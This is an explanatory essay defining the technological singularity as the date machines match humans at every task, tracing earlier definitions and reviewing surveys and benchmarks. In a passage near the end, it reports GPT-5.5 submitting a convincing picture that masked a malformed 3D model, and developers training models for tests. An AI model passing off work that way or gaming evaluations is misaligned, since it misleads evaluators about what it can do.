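# Defining the Singularity as the Point Where Computers Match Humans at Everything

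## What "the singularity" has been used to mean

The technological singularity, usually just "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in human history that new technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), would bring about. Writers have used the name for quite different events. Some mean the arrival of a mind greater than any human's. Others mean a period of extremely fast change, a chain reaction in which machines design better machines, or the limit of what people can foresee. A plainer usage makes it the date on which computers can do everything humans can do at least as well. This is the parity definition, named after capability parity, the state that begins on that date. Whether the date coincides with any of the other events depends on what each author meant. The word entered the debate through two different analogies, one from mathematics and one from the physics of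 black holes.

### The singularity in mathematics and in a black hole

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. The formula works for every other x. The singularity has an exact location, but it is a property of the formula, and nothing in the world has to become infinite there. Physicists usually read an infinity in their equations as a sign that the theory no longer holds at that point. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) illustrates this with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain mathematical singularities but remain usable away from them.

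A black hole has a singularity at its centre, where Einstein's general relativity fails because it gives matter an infinite density. Some distance out lies the event horizon, the boundary from within which no light or signal can return. Density is not infinite there, and an astronaut falling into a very large black hole could cross the horizon without noticing anything, though nobody outside could find out what happened next. Writers who apply the word "singularity" to the future of technology have tended to use it for something more like the event horizon, a point beyond which we can't know what happens.

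Sandberg complains that the borrowed name leads people to assume that something must become infinite, and so to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) grants that a rapid rise of machine speed and intelligence towards their physical limits might not be a singularity in the strict sense, but thinks the resemblance is close enough to excuse the name.

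### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. He gives the idea only that one sentence, following a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day lose interest in science. He does not say when the conversation took place, which of them used the word, or what would bring the end about. Elsewhere in the obituary he describes von Neumann's work on computers but does not connect it to the singularity. As far as Ulam's sentence defines an event, it is an acceleration that reaches a limit.

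The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", so one that only equalled the cleverest person would not qualify. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Later writers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

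Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, established "the singularity" as a term. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" because nobody could see through it, though strictly it is a black hole's horizon that blocks the view. He had noticed the problem in science fiction, where writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

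The fuller statement came ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium with NASA sponsorship, identifies the event as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence and names four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman;
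- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would go much faster once such minds drove it, and would probably include the creation of still greater minds.

Vinge took Ulam's account to mean that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. Yet some pages later he also calls the intellectual runaway the "essence". A superhuman machine that nobody, including the machine itself, managed to improve would supply the superhumanity without the runaway. Vinge expected both to happen together, so he had little reason to choose between them.

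Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, which describes a future period when technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The definition doesn't mention how intelligent machines would be. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, 16 years later, and he repeated both dates in 2024.

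### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's book are both growth accounts because they define the singularity by acceleration, that is, by the shape or speed of a growth curve. "Acceleration" is a loose word for curves that behave very differently.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. People call it accelerating because the amount added each year keeps rising, but the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate itself rises with the level reached, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Its simplest formula is C/(T − t), where t is the present date, T a fixed later date and C a constant. This is 1/x again, with the time left until T in place of x. At T the formula reaches infinity, and such a date is called a finite-time singularity. As with gravity, the sensible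 reading is that the formula must fail by then, because some factor that the model leaves out has taken over.

In the following example both quantities start at 1 in year 0, and both take 40 years over their first doubling.

| Level reached | Doublings so far | Year, exponential growth | Year, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 3 | 120 | 70 |
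| 16 | 4 | 160 | 75 |
| 32 | 5 | 200 | 77.5 |
| infinite | no limit | never | 80 |

The exponential quantity grows by about 1.75% a year throughout. The hyperbolic one starts more slowly, at 1.25% a year, but its growth rate rises to 5% when its level reaches 4 and 40% when it reaches 32. Its first five doublings take 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and the total never passes 80 years, no matter how many more follow.

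The "doublings so far" column is also a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 to 2 is therefore as long as the step from 16 to 32. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the second step would be sixteen times as long. Exponential growth plotted on a logarithmic axis is a straight line, while hyperbolic growth still bends upwards.

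Some curves grow faster than any ordinary exponential but stay finite at every date. Sandberg works through one example, a model of Kurzweil's in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil had considered faster formulas and tentatively ruled them out, largely because he found infinite information implausible. So Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a singularity, did not have a mathematical one in mind.

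### Attempts to sort the meanings

By 2007, people were confusing the different meanings of "the singularity" enough to irritate Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and advocate of the intelligence explosion. In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating-change school, to which he assigned Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. The core claim of the event-horizon school, Vinge's, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that the resulting future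 will be different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, for the same reason that a weaker player cannot predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move. The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, Good's, is that minds made smarter by technology can use the extra intelligence to make themselves smarter again, creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence, meaning minds vastly more powerful than human ones, before physical limits stop the process.

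Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, no such description is possible. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the description is wrong, because progress would by then have outpaced Moore's law. This seems right, so someone who announces "the singularity" without saying which one may be making claims that cannot all be true.

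Sandberg counted nine meanings two years later. Five are close to Yudkowsky's schools: accelerating change, technology that speeds up the making of better technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence alone, and the prediction horizon. The other four differ more from those schools. One is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular life. Another is a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection increases both rewards and instability until a crisis forces a change. A third is the inflexion point of growth that follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve towards a ceiling. Progress is fastest at that point and slows afterwards. The last is literally infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, find plausible.

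He also found disagreements that cut across the list. Authors differ over whether the singularity would happen to one machine or a small group, or to the whole economy, and whether it would take place on the timescale of computers or of history. They also differ over whether the important thing is the moment, the process or the long trend behind it. He thinks Vinge's essay mixes several of the nine meanings, and he mentions critics who would rather drop the word.

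A third approach looked for what the serious versions have in common. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity broadly, as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. The summary of their volume on the Eden Study website divides the field into two scenarios, one in which software minds improve themselves in runaway cycles and another in which people enhance themselves into a posthuman species. The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* draws a template from their work, in which a singularity hypothesis claims that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Amnon Eden later specified the quantity, arguing that careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration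 and discontinuity.

### How the parity definition compares

A machine could match people at everything without any of Eden's three features. It need not be superintelligent, and it could arrive through slow, steady progress. Civilisation might look much the same a week later, particularly if the machine cost more to run than the people it matched.

Parity with humans differs from each of the older definitions in a slightly different way. Good's machine must far surpass the cleverest human, which parity doesn't require. But parity may cover a wider range of tasks, because "everything humans can do" could include plumbing and nursing, while Good spoke only of intellectual activities. Vinge's event could happen without parity if interfaces with computers made a group of people superhuman while computers on their own still lagged. Parity could also happen without Vinge's event, though he wrote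 that if a machine can equal us, there is little doubt that someone will build a better one shortly afterwards. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better as well as faster. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed would still not arrive at human insights. By his definition, a machine that matched a person in quality of thought and ran a thousand times faster would already be weakly superhuman.

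The closest model in the technical literature is one that Sandberg calls a linear takeover and traces to a sketch by Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line, a + bt. Machines reach parity when t = (X − a)/b, at least if a single number can represent intelligence. People would probably still experience this as a sudden leap. Sandberg's explanation is that we are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below our own, so a machine that has improved steadily for decades seems to stand still until it enters the narrow human range, and then seems to pass through it very quickly. Sandberg classifies the model under the emergence of superintelligence because the machine line continues upwards, and the crossing point has no special role in the model.

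Journalists have used the term to mean something close to parity for years. A 2011 *New Yorker* passage quoted in SF Dictionary explains the singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, "if not stronger". The writer credits that meaning to Kurzweil, but his own book gives a different one. The dictionary's own definition refers to AI outpacing human intelligence rather than just matching it.

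Yudkowsky set aside the inflexion-point meaning because it was only a definition, which picked out a moment but offered no premises, consequences or reason to care about it. The same objection can be made against the parity definition, though he was not discussing it. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each tied their event to a claim about how it would change the world, but the parity definition contains no such claim. Someone who thinks the date of parity matters has to argue separately for its consequences, for instance that human-level machines would speed up AI research or the economy.

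## The parity definition, stated exactly

The parity definition rests on the informal statement that the singularity is the point where computers can do everything humans can, at least as well. This statement is common but has no canonical source. Similar published definitions differ from it in small ways, and most require machines to surpass people. For example, *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) defines the singularity as the possibility of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the breadth of a human mind, that surpasses human intelligence. It later adds two conditions, that someone can copy the AGI and that its existence becomes known.

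The words "at least as well" matter for tasks with a ceiling. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better, and a definition that required machines to surpass people at everything could never be met. Where performance rises smoothly, requiring machines to surpass people rather than equal them hardly changes the date, because a machine that has caught up will soon be ahead.

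### Weak and strong singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov separates two definitions that other writers tend to treat as one. In his weak singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In his strong singularity, machine intelligence grows hyperbolically, approaching infinity in finite time. In his growth model, the strong singularity follows the weak one because machines take over the engineering once they are as good at it as people.

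Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because he considers the weak one ambiguous. There is no agreed measure of intelligence, and different measures give very different dates. He roughly measures it by computing speed in FLOPS, or arithmetical operations per second. The estimates he cites for the human brain run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of 10¹⁹, while Summit, a supercomputer of the time, reached about 10¹⁷. Summit was therefore some 3,000 times faster than a brain by the lowest estimate and 100 million times slower by the highest. He assumes that speed doubles every 18 months, so a tenfold increase takes about five years. By this measure, the weak singularity could have happened some 17 years before Summit or could come 40 years after it.

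The strong definition avoids this problem because a quantity that grows past every finite level also passes the human level, wherever that is. But Kendiukhov concedes that an infinite level of AI is impossible in practice, so the formula that gives an exact date for his strong singularity must fail by that date. The weak singularity could happen, although its definition is vague.

The parity definition is closely related to the weak singularity, but it compares machines with people one task at a time and needs no overall measure of intelligence. This replaces one very hard measurement with many easier ones.

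### A formal statement

Take a stated set of tasks, numbered 1 to n, and score each on a scale where higher is better. For task i, let hᵢ be the score of a stated human comparator, and let mᵢ(t) be the best score that machines can reach at date t. The matching date of the task, dᵢ, is the date from which machines stay at or above the human score:

dᵢ = the earliest t such that mᵢ(s) ≥ hᵢ for every s ≥ t

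The parity date, P, is the latest of the matching dates:

P = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

If any task has no matching date, there is no parity date. In the following invented example, the whole set has three tasks, and testers score the machines every five years.

| Task | Human score | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Matching date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 80 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 98 | year 5 |
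| Reading an X-ray | 80 | 82 | 78 | 90 | 95 | year 10 |
| Folding laundry | 90 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 92 | year 15 |
| Average of the three | 83 | 54 | 68 | 85 | 95 | year 10 |

The parity date is year 15, when machines learn the last task, folding laundry. Machines were ahead of humans at reading X-rays in year 0 but fell behind by year 5, perhaps because hospitals had bought a new kind of scanner that the software handled badly. The definition therefore requires machines to stay at the human score, not just reach it once.

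The computer's average score passes the human average in year 10, five years before parity, because high scores in translation offset low scores in laundry. Someone who measured intelligence as a single number would announce a weak singularity in year 10. The gap between that date and parity is wider when AI is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

Because P is a maximum, adding a task or raising the human score can delay the parity date or leave it unchanged, but never bring it forward. Without laundry, for example, parity arrives in year 10. Comparing the machines with a translator who scores 97 then delays it to year 15.

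Defining the parity date as a maximum also complicates forecasts. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 90% chance of a matching date before 2040. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines will match people at all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a hundred such tasks, it is less than one in 30,000. But if one advance would deliver all the tasks, the chance stays at 90% however many there are. So two people can agree on the odds for every task and still disagree widely about parity if they disagree about how strongly the tasks are correlated.

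### What the sentence leaves open

The formal statement leaves some terms undefined, and the informal sentence doesn't define them either. The most important is the set of tasks. "Everything humans can do" could mean every paid occupation, every intellectual task, or every activity, including raising children and playing the violin. The parity date depends on progress in robotics only if the set includes physical work. In that case, parity may not arrive until a machine can rewire an old house, however good software has become at law or mathematics.

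The definition also leaves open whether a computer must match the median adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. The choice affects when a computer counts as matching humans, since chess programs could beat most people long before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. No single person can do everything that humans can do, so a computer that met the definition literally would have to match the combined abilities of many people. If the standard were the best person at each task, it would have to match the best surgeon at surgery and the best poet at poetry.

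The definition also leaves open whether one machine must do everything or different machines may do different tasks. Under the second reading, a chess program and a translation program together cover chess and translation, while the first requires one machine that can do both. A single system can't reach parity before a collection of systems does, and might reach it much later. The plural "computers" suggests that many are allowed, but people who picture the singularity as the arrival of a mind usually mean a single system.

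The sentence also doesn't specify cost or speed. A machine that takes a month to draft a contract and costs ten times as much as a lawyer could still match the lawyer in quality, but it would not put any lawyers out of work.

Lastly, saying that machines "can do" a task can mean at least three things: engineers could build a machine that does it, such a machine exists, or people use one for that task. These become true in that order, and years may separate them.

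### The AI Impacts surveys

Forecasts depend heavily on such choices. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as qualifying for a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

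The HLMI definition specifies several things the parity sentence leaves open. It covers physical work, sets a condition on cost, and uses "can" in its weaker sense. Its requirements for quality and cost are stricter than the parity sentence's, so for the same tasks and human workers, the HLMI date can't come before the parity date. But it excludes the parts of tasks that only a human could do well, which the parity sentence, read literally, includes.

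A second group of respondents was asked about the full automation of labour. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when every occupation meets that condition. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility are the same. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

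For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year and offered them $50 each. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Of the respondents, 1,714 answered the HLMI question and 774 the one about full automation. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Reports often mistake it for the date given by the median researcher.

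AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the round's two main dates.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
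| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later. That is more than five times the 13 years by which the HLMI date had moved earlier since 2022, the change that made the news. The groups differed less over the near future, with the average chance reaching 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation.

Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The earlier preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) adds two guesses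 from trying out the questions. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and they may take automation to mean that employers have adopted the machines, despite the instruction.

Both guesses concern details that the parity definition leaves open. The first is about whether physical work counts, and the second is about whether machines must actually do the work or only be able to do it. The fact that parity depends on the last task machines master may also play a part. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and truck drivers one by one is likely to see many separate obstacles, while it is easy to imagine one general machine doing "every task". Whatever the cause, a forecast of "human-level AI" is hard to interpret without the exact question.

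The HLMI date also fits poorly with some of the same survey's forecasts for single tasks. The date for all tasks should be no earlier than the date for any single task. But in 2023 the respondents expected HLMI in 24 years and expected machines to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, in 27 years. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so a machine could outperform every mathematician and still not solve them. It does suggest that people who estimate a date for "every task" don't go through the tasks and take the latest date.

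The forecast also depended on the answer format. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, in about 2040. The other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years ahead, in about 2057. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, and the published date of 2047 combines their answers with equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so the combined date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

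*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasting, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Only about 10% of those invited to the 2024 round answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the relevant venues. The answers also predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026. The move towards earlier dates over four rounds is fair evidence that opinion has changed, but any single year in the table is a weak guide to when parity will come.

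### Other panels and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to a panel of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with a strong record. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel answered questions about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario and AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Answers about effects can't be turned into a parity date, since AI could change a country a great deal without matching people at everything.

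The panel's experts disagree widely even about a single, sharply defined task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey, one quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

A looser definition can put the date in the past. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and 22.3% is only 23 people. The poll's definition shares the words "at least as well" with the parity sentence and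 differs mainly in requiring "a wide range" of tasks rather than "everything".

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Cybernews's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | every task | every occupation | a wide range of intellectual tasks |
| Human comparator | human workers | human workers | well-trained human |
| Standard | better and cheaper | better and cheaper | at least as well |
| Latest answer | even odds by 2042 | even odds by 2098 | 22.3% say it exists |

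### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so he doesn't equate the two. If "human-level" meant parity in every task, his forecast would put the singularity, under the parity definition, in 2029.

Kurzweil could also be right about one date and wrong about the other. Machines might match people in 2029 but change life much more slowly over the next decade or two than he expects. That would be a singularity under the parity definition but not under Kurzweil's.

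### What the definition gains

Every score in the formal statement of the parity definition can be finite. The physical limits that rule out Kendiukhov's strong singularity would therefore rule out parity only if they also prevented machines from being as capable as people.

The parity definition also doesn't require a particular growth law. Kendiukhov himself notes that if the singularity is the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, the growth before it may be linear or slower. Knowing the growth law isn't enough to predict the date. A forecaster also needs to know how far AI is from the human score, because exponential growth from a very low level can take longer to reach that score than linear growth from just below it.

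In principle, people can test for parity by fixing the tasks, the human comparator and the conditions, then scoring machines and people side by side. The AI Impacts surveys list 39 tasks that suggest what such a test might include, such as folding laundry or installing the electrical wiring in a new home. A single task on which machines still score below the human comparator is enough to refute a claim that parity has arrived.

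Confirming it is harder. Testers would have to cover the whole set, and because machines must stay at the human score, later results could overturn an announced date, as the X-rays did in the example. Confirmation is laborious but possible for a finite list, whereas "everything" could always include a task that nobody thought to test.

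## Hard cases for "everything" and "at least as well"

### The last task

Because "everything" allows no exceptions, the parity date is the date when machines match humans at the last remaining task. The table below gives an invented matching date for each of five tasks, and the parity date if that task is left out.

| Task | Matching date | Parity date without this task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 2027 | 2068 |
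| Translating a novel | 2029 | 2068 |
| Diagnosing a rash from a photograph | 2031 | 2068 |
| Cooking in a stranger's kitchen | 2044 | 2068 |
| Rewiring an old house | 2068 | 2044 |

With all five tasks, parity arrives in 2068. Leaving out any one of the first four changes nothing, but leaving out the wiring brings the date forward 24 years, to 2044. Leaving out the cooking as well brings it forward to 2031. Adding a sixth task that computers will match humans at in 2090, say calming a frightened toddler, would delay parity by 22 years. Two people could agree on when computers will match humans at each task and still put the singularity 59 years apart because they drew up different lists. A company could use this to announce the singularity early by leaving out whatever its machines do badly, and a sceptic could postpone it by adding one more task.

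Some useful dates do depend on the last remaining case, though. Smallpox stopped spreading naturally in 1977, when the last outbreak ended in Somalia, and that date is meaningful even though most countries had been free of the disease for years. But health officials couldn't choose which countries counted, the way someone testing for parity could choose the tasks, and a single remaining outbreak could have spread the virus again. Defenders of the parity definition can address the first difference by publishing the list of tasks before testing begins. Whether one unmastered task matters as much as one outbreak is an economic question.

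The problem would also be smaller if computers matched humans at different tasks at around the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI improves in "crashing waves", becoming good at a narrow group of tasks all at once, or in "rising tides", improving gradually across a broad range. It uses more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and finds mostly rising tides. This is evidence against a long tail of late matching dates among tasks that a language model can attempt in text, but it doesn't cover physical work such as cooking or wiring. Even if AI improves evenly across tasks, it will match humans at the hardest ones last.

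### Far ahead at some tasks, behind at others

In the example, by the time machines could rewire a house, they would have matched programmers for 41 years and would presumably be far ahead of them. There would never be a day when machines and people were equal. The changes people care about might also have come decades before the parity date.

The phrase "at least as well" answers the first complaint because it allows machines to be far ahead at most tasks. The parity date therefore marks when humans lose their last advantage, and the name "parity" misleads only if it suggests equality. The complaint about timing is harder to answer, and results from 2025 and 2026 suggest it is serious.

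*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It tests ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills. The table shows the paper's scores for two OpenAI models.

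| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

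GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Strong domains can offset weak ones in a total of 57%, but a total of 100% requires full marks in all ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes this kind of averaging, because an extreme weakness in one domain usually impairs a person as a whole, and compares models under a range of averages instead. The geometric mean, a well-known average that penalizes weakness, is the tenth root of the product when there are ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. The parity definition is stricter still, since only the weakest result counts.

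*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that the 2025 systems fail this test of AGI, because the test requires parity across the whole profile. It also notes that the psychological theory is independent of the AI debate, but that how to adapt and weight the tests for machines were matters of judgment.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on paid work instead of mental abilities. As Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains, the test consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed through Upwork, including logos, reports, animations and architectural models. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share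 of projects that pass. This is nearly the parity definition applied to a fixed list of projects, with parity at 100%. A 100% rate may be too strict a standard for human-level work, since a second freelancer with the same brief would presumably sometimes fall short of the first.

The best system successfully completed 2.5% of the projects at the test's launch in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November with 41.3%, followed by a model with 21.3%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale, says that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen objects that this is a forecast and that a percentage cannot keep doubling. One more doubling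 would take the score to about 83%, and a second would exceed 100%.

The July results in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also show that the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In minutes, the models finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. So a forecaster can't identify the last task at which computers will match humans by looking for the one that takes people longest.

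The Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The AI judge passed 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people had passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software. Current AI does this badly, so testing for parity needs human judges for now.

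*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) presents a test of whether AI can operate a computer through long professional workflows that involve several applications. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the test has 108 tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, and can be scored in two ways. Binary scoring counts a task only if the final result is fully correct, while partial scoring gives credit for unfinished work. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 72.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, without specifying the scoring method. A system that did 73% of every task but finished none would get 73% under partial scoring and zero under binary scoring. Only the binary score would be relevant to parity, and only when compared with a human score on the same tasks.

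The research institute Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own work. It tested six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a test of newer versions of both and four other models, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Hong, Burnham and Bye think benchmarks tend to overstate AI's abilities, partly because their designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and partly because developers sometimes train models for the test.

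Evidence on physical work is thinner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the 27.6% of Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robot control, and its description of a video of the model controlling real robots as they unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. This is rapid progress, if the company's account is right. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult, and without a human score on the same tasks, the 64.9% doesn't show how close the model is to human performance.

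The unevenness is clearest in the results of a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The table shows this score beside the model's other results.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | carry out long workflows on a computer | 72.6% |
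| Epoch's own work | satisfy a marking scheme for office tasks | 65% |
| RoboDojo | control a simulated robot | 29.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | equal or beat a freelancer's work | 20.8% |

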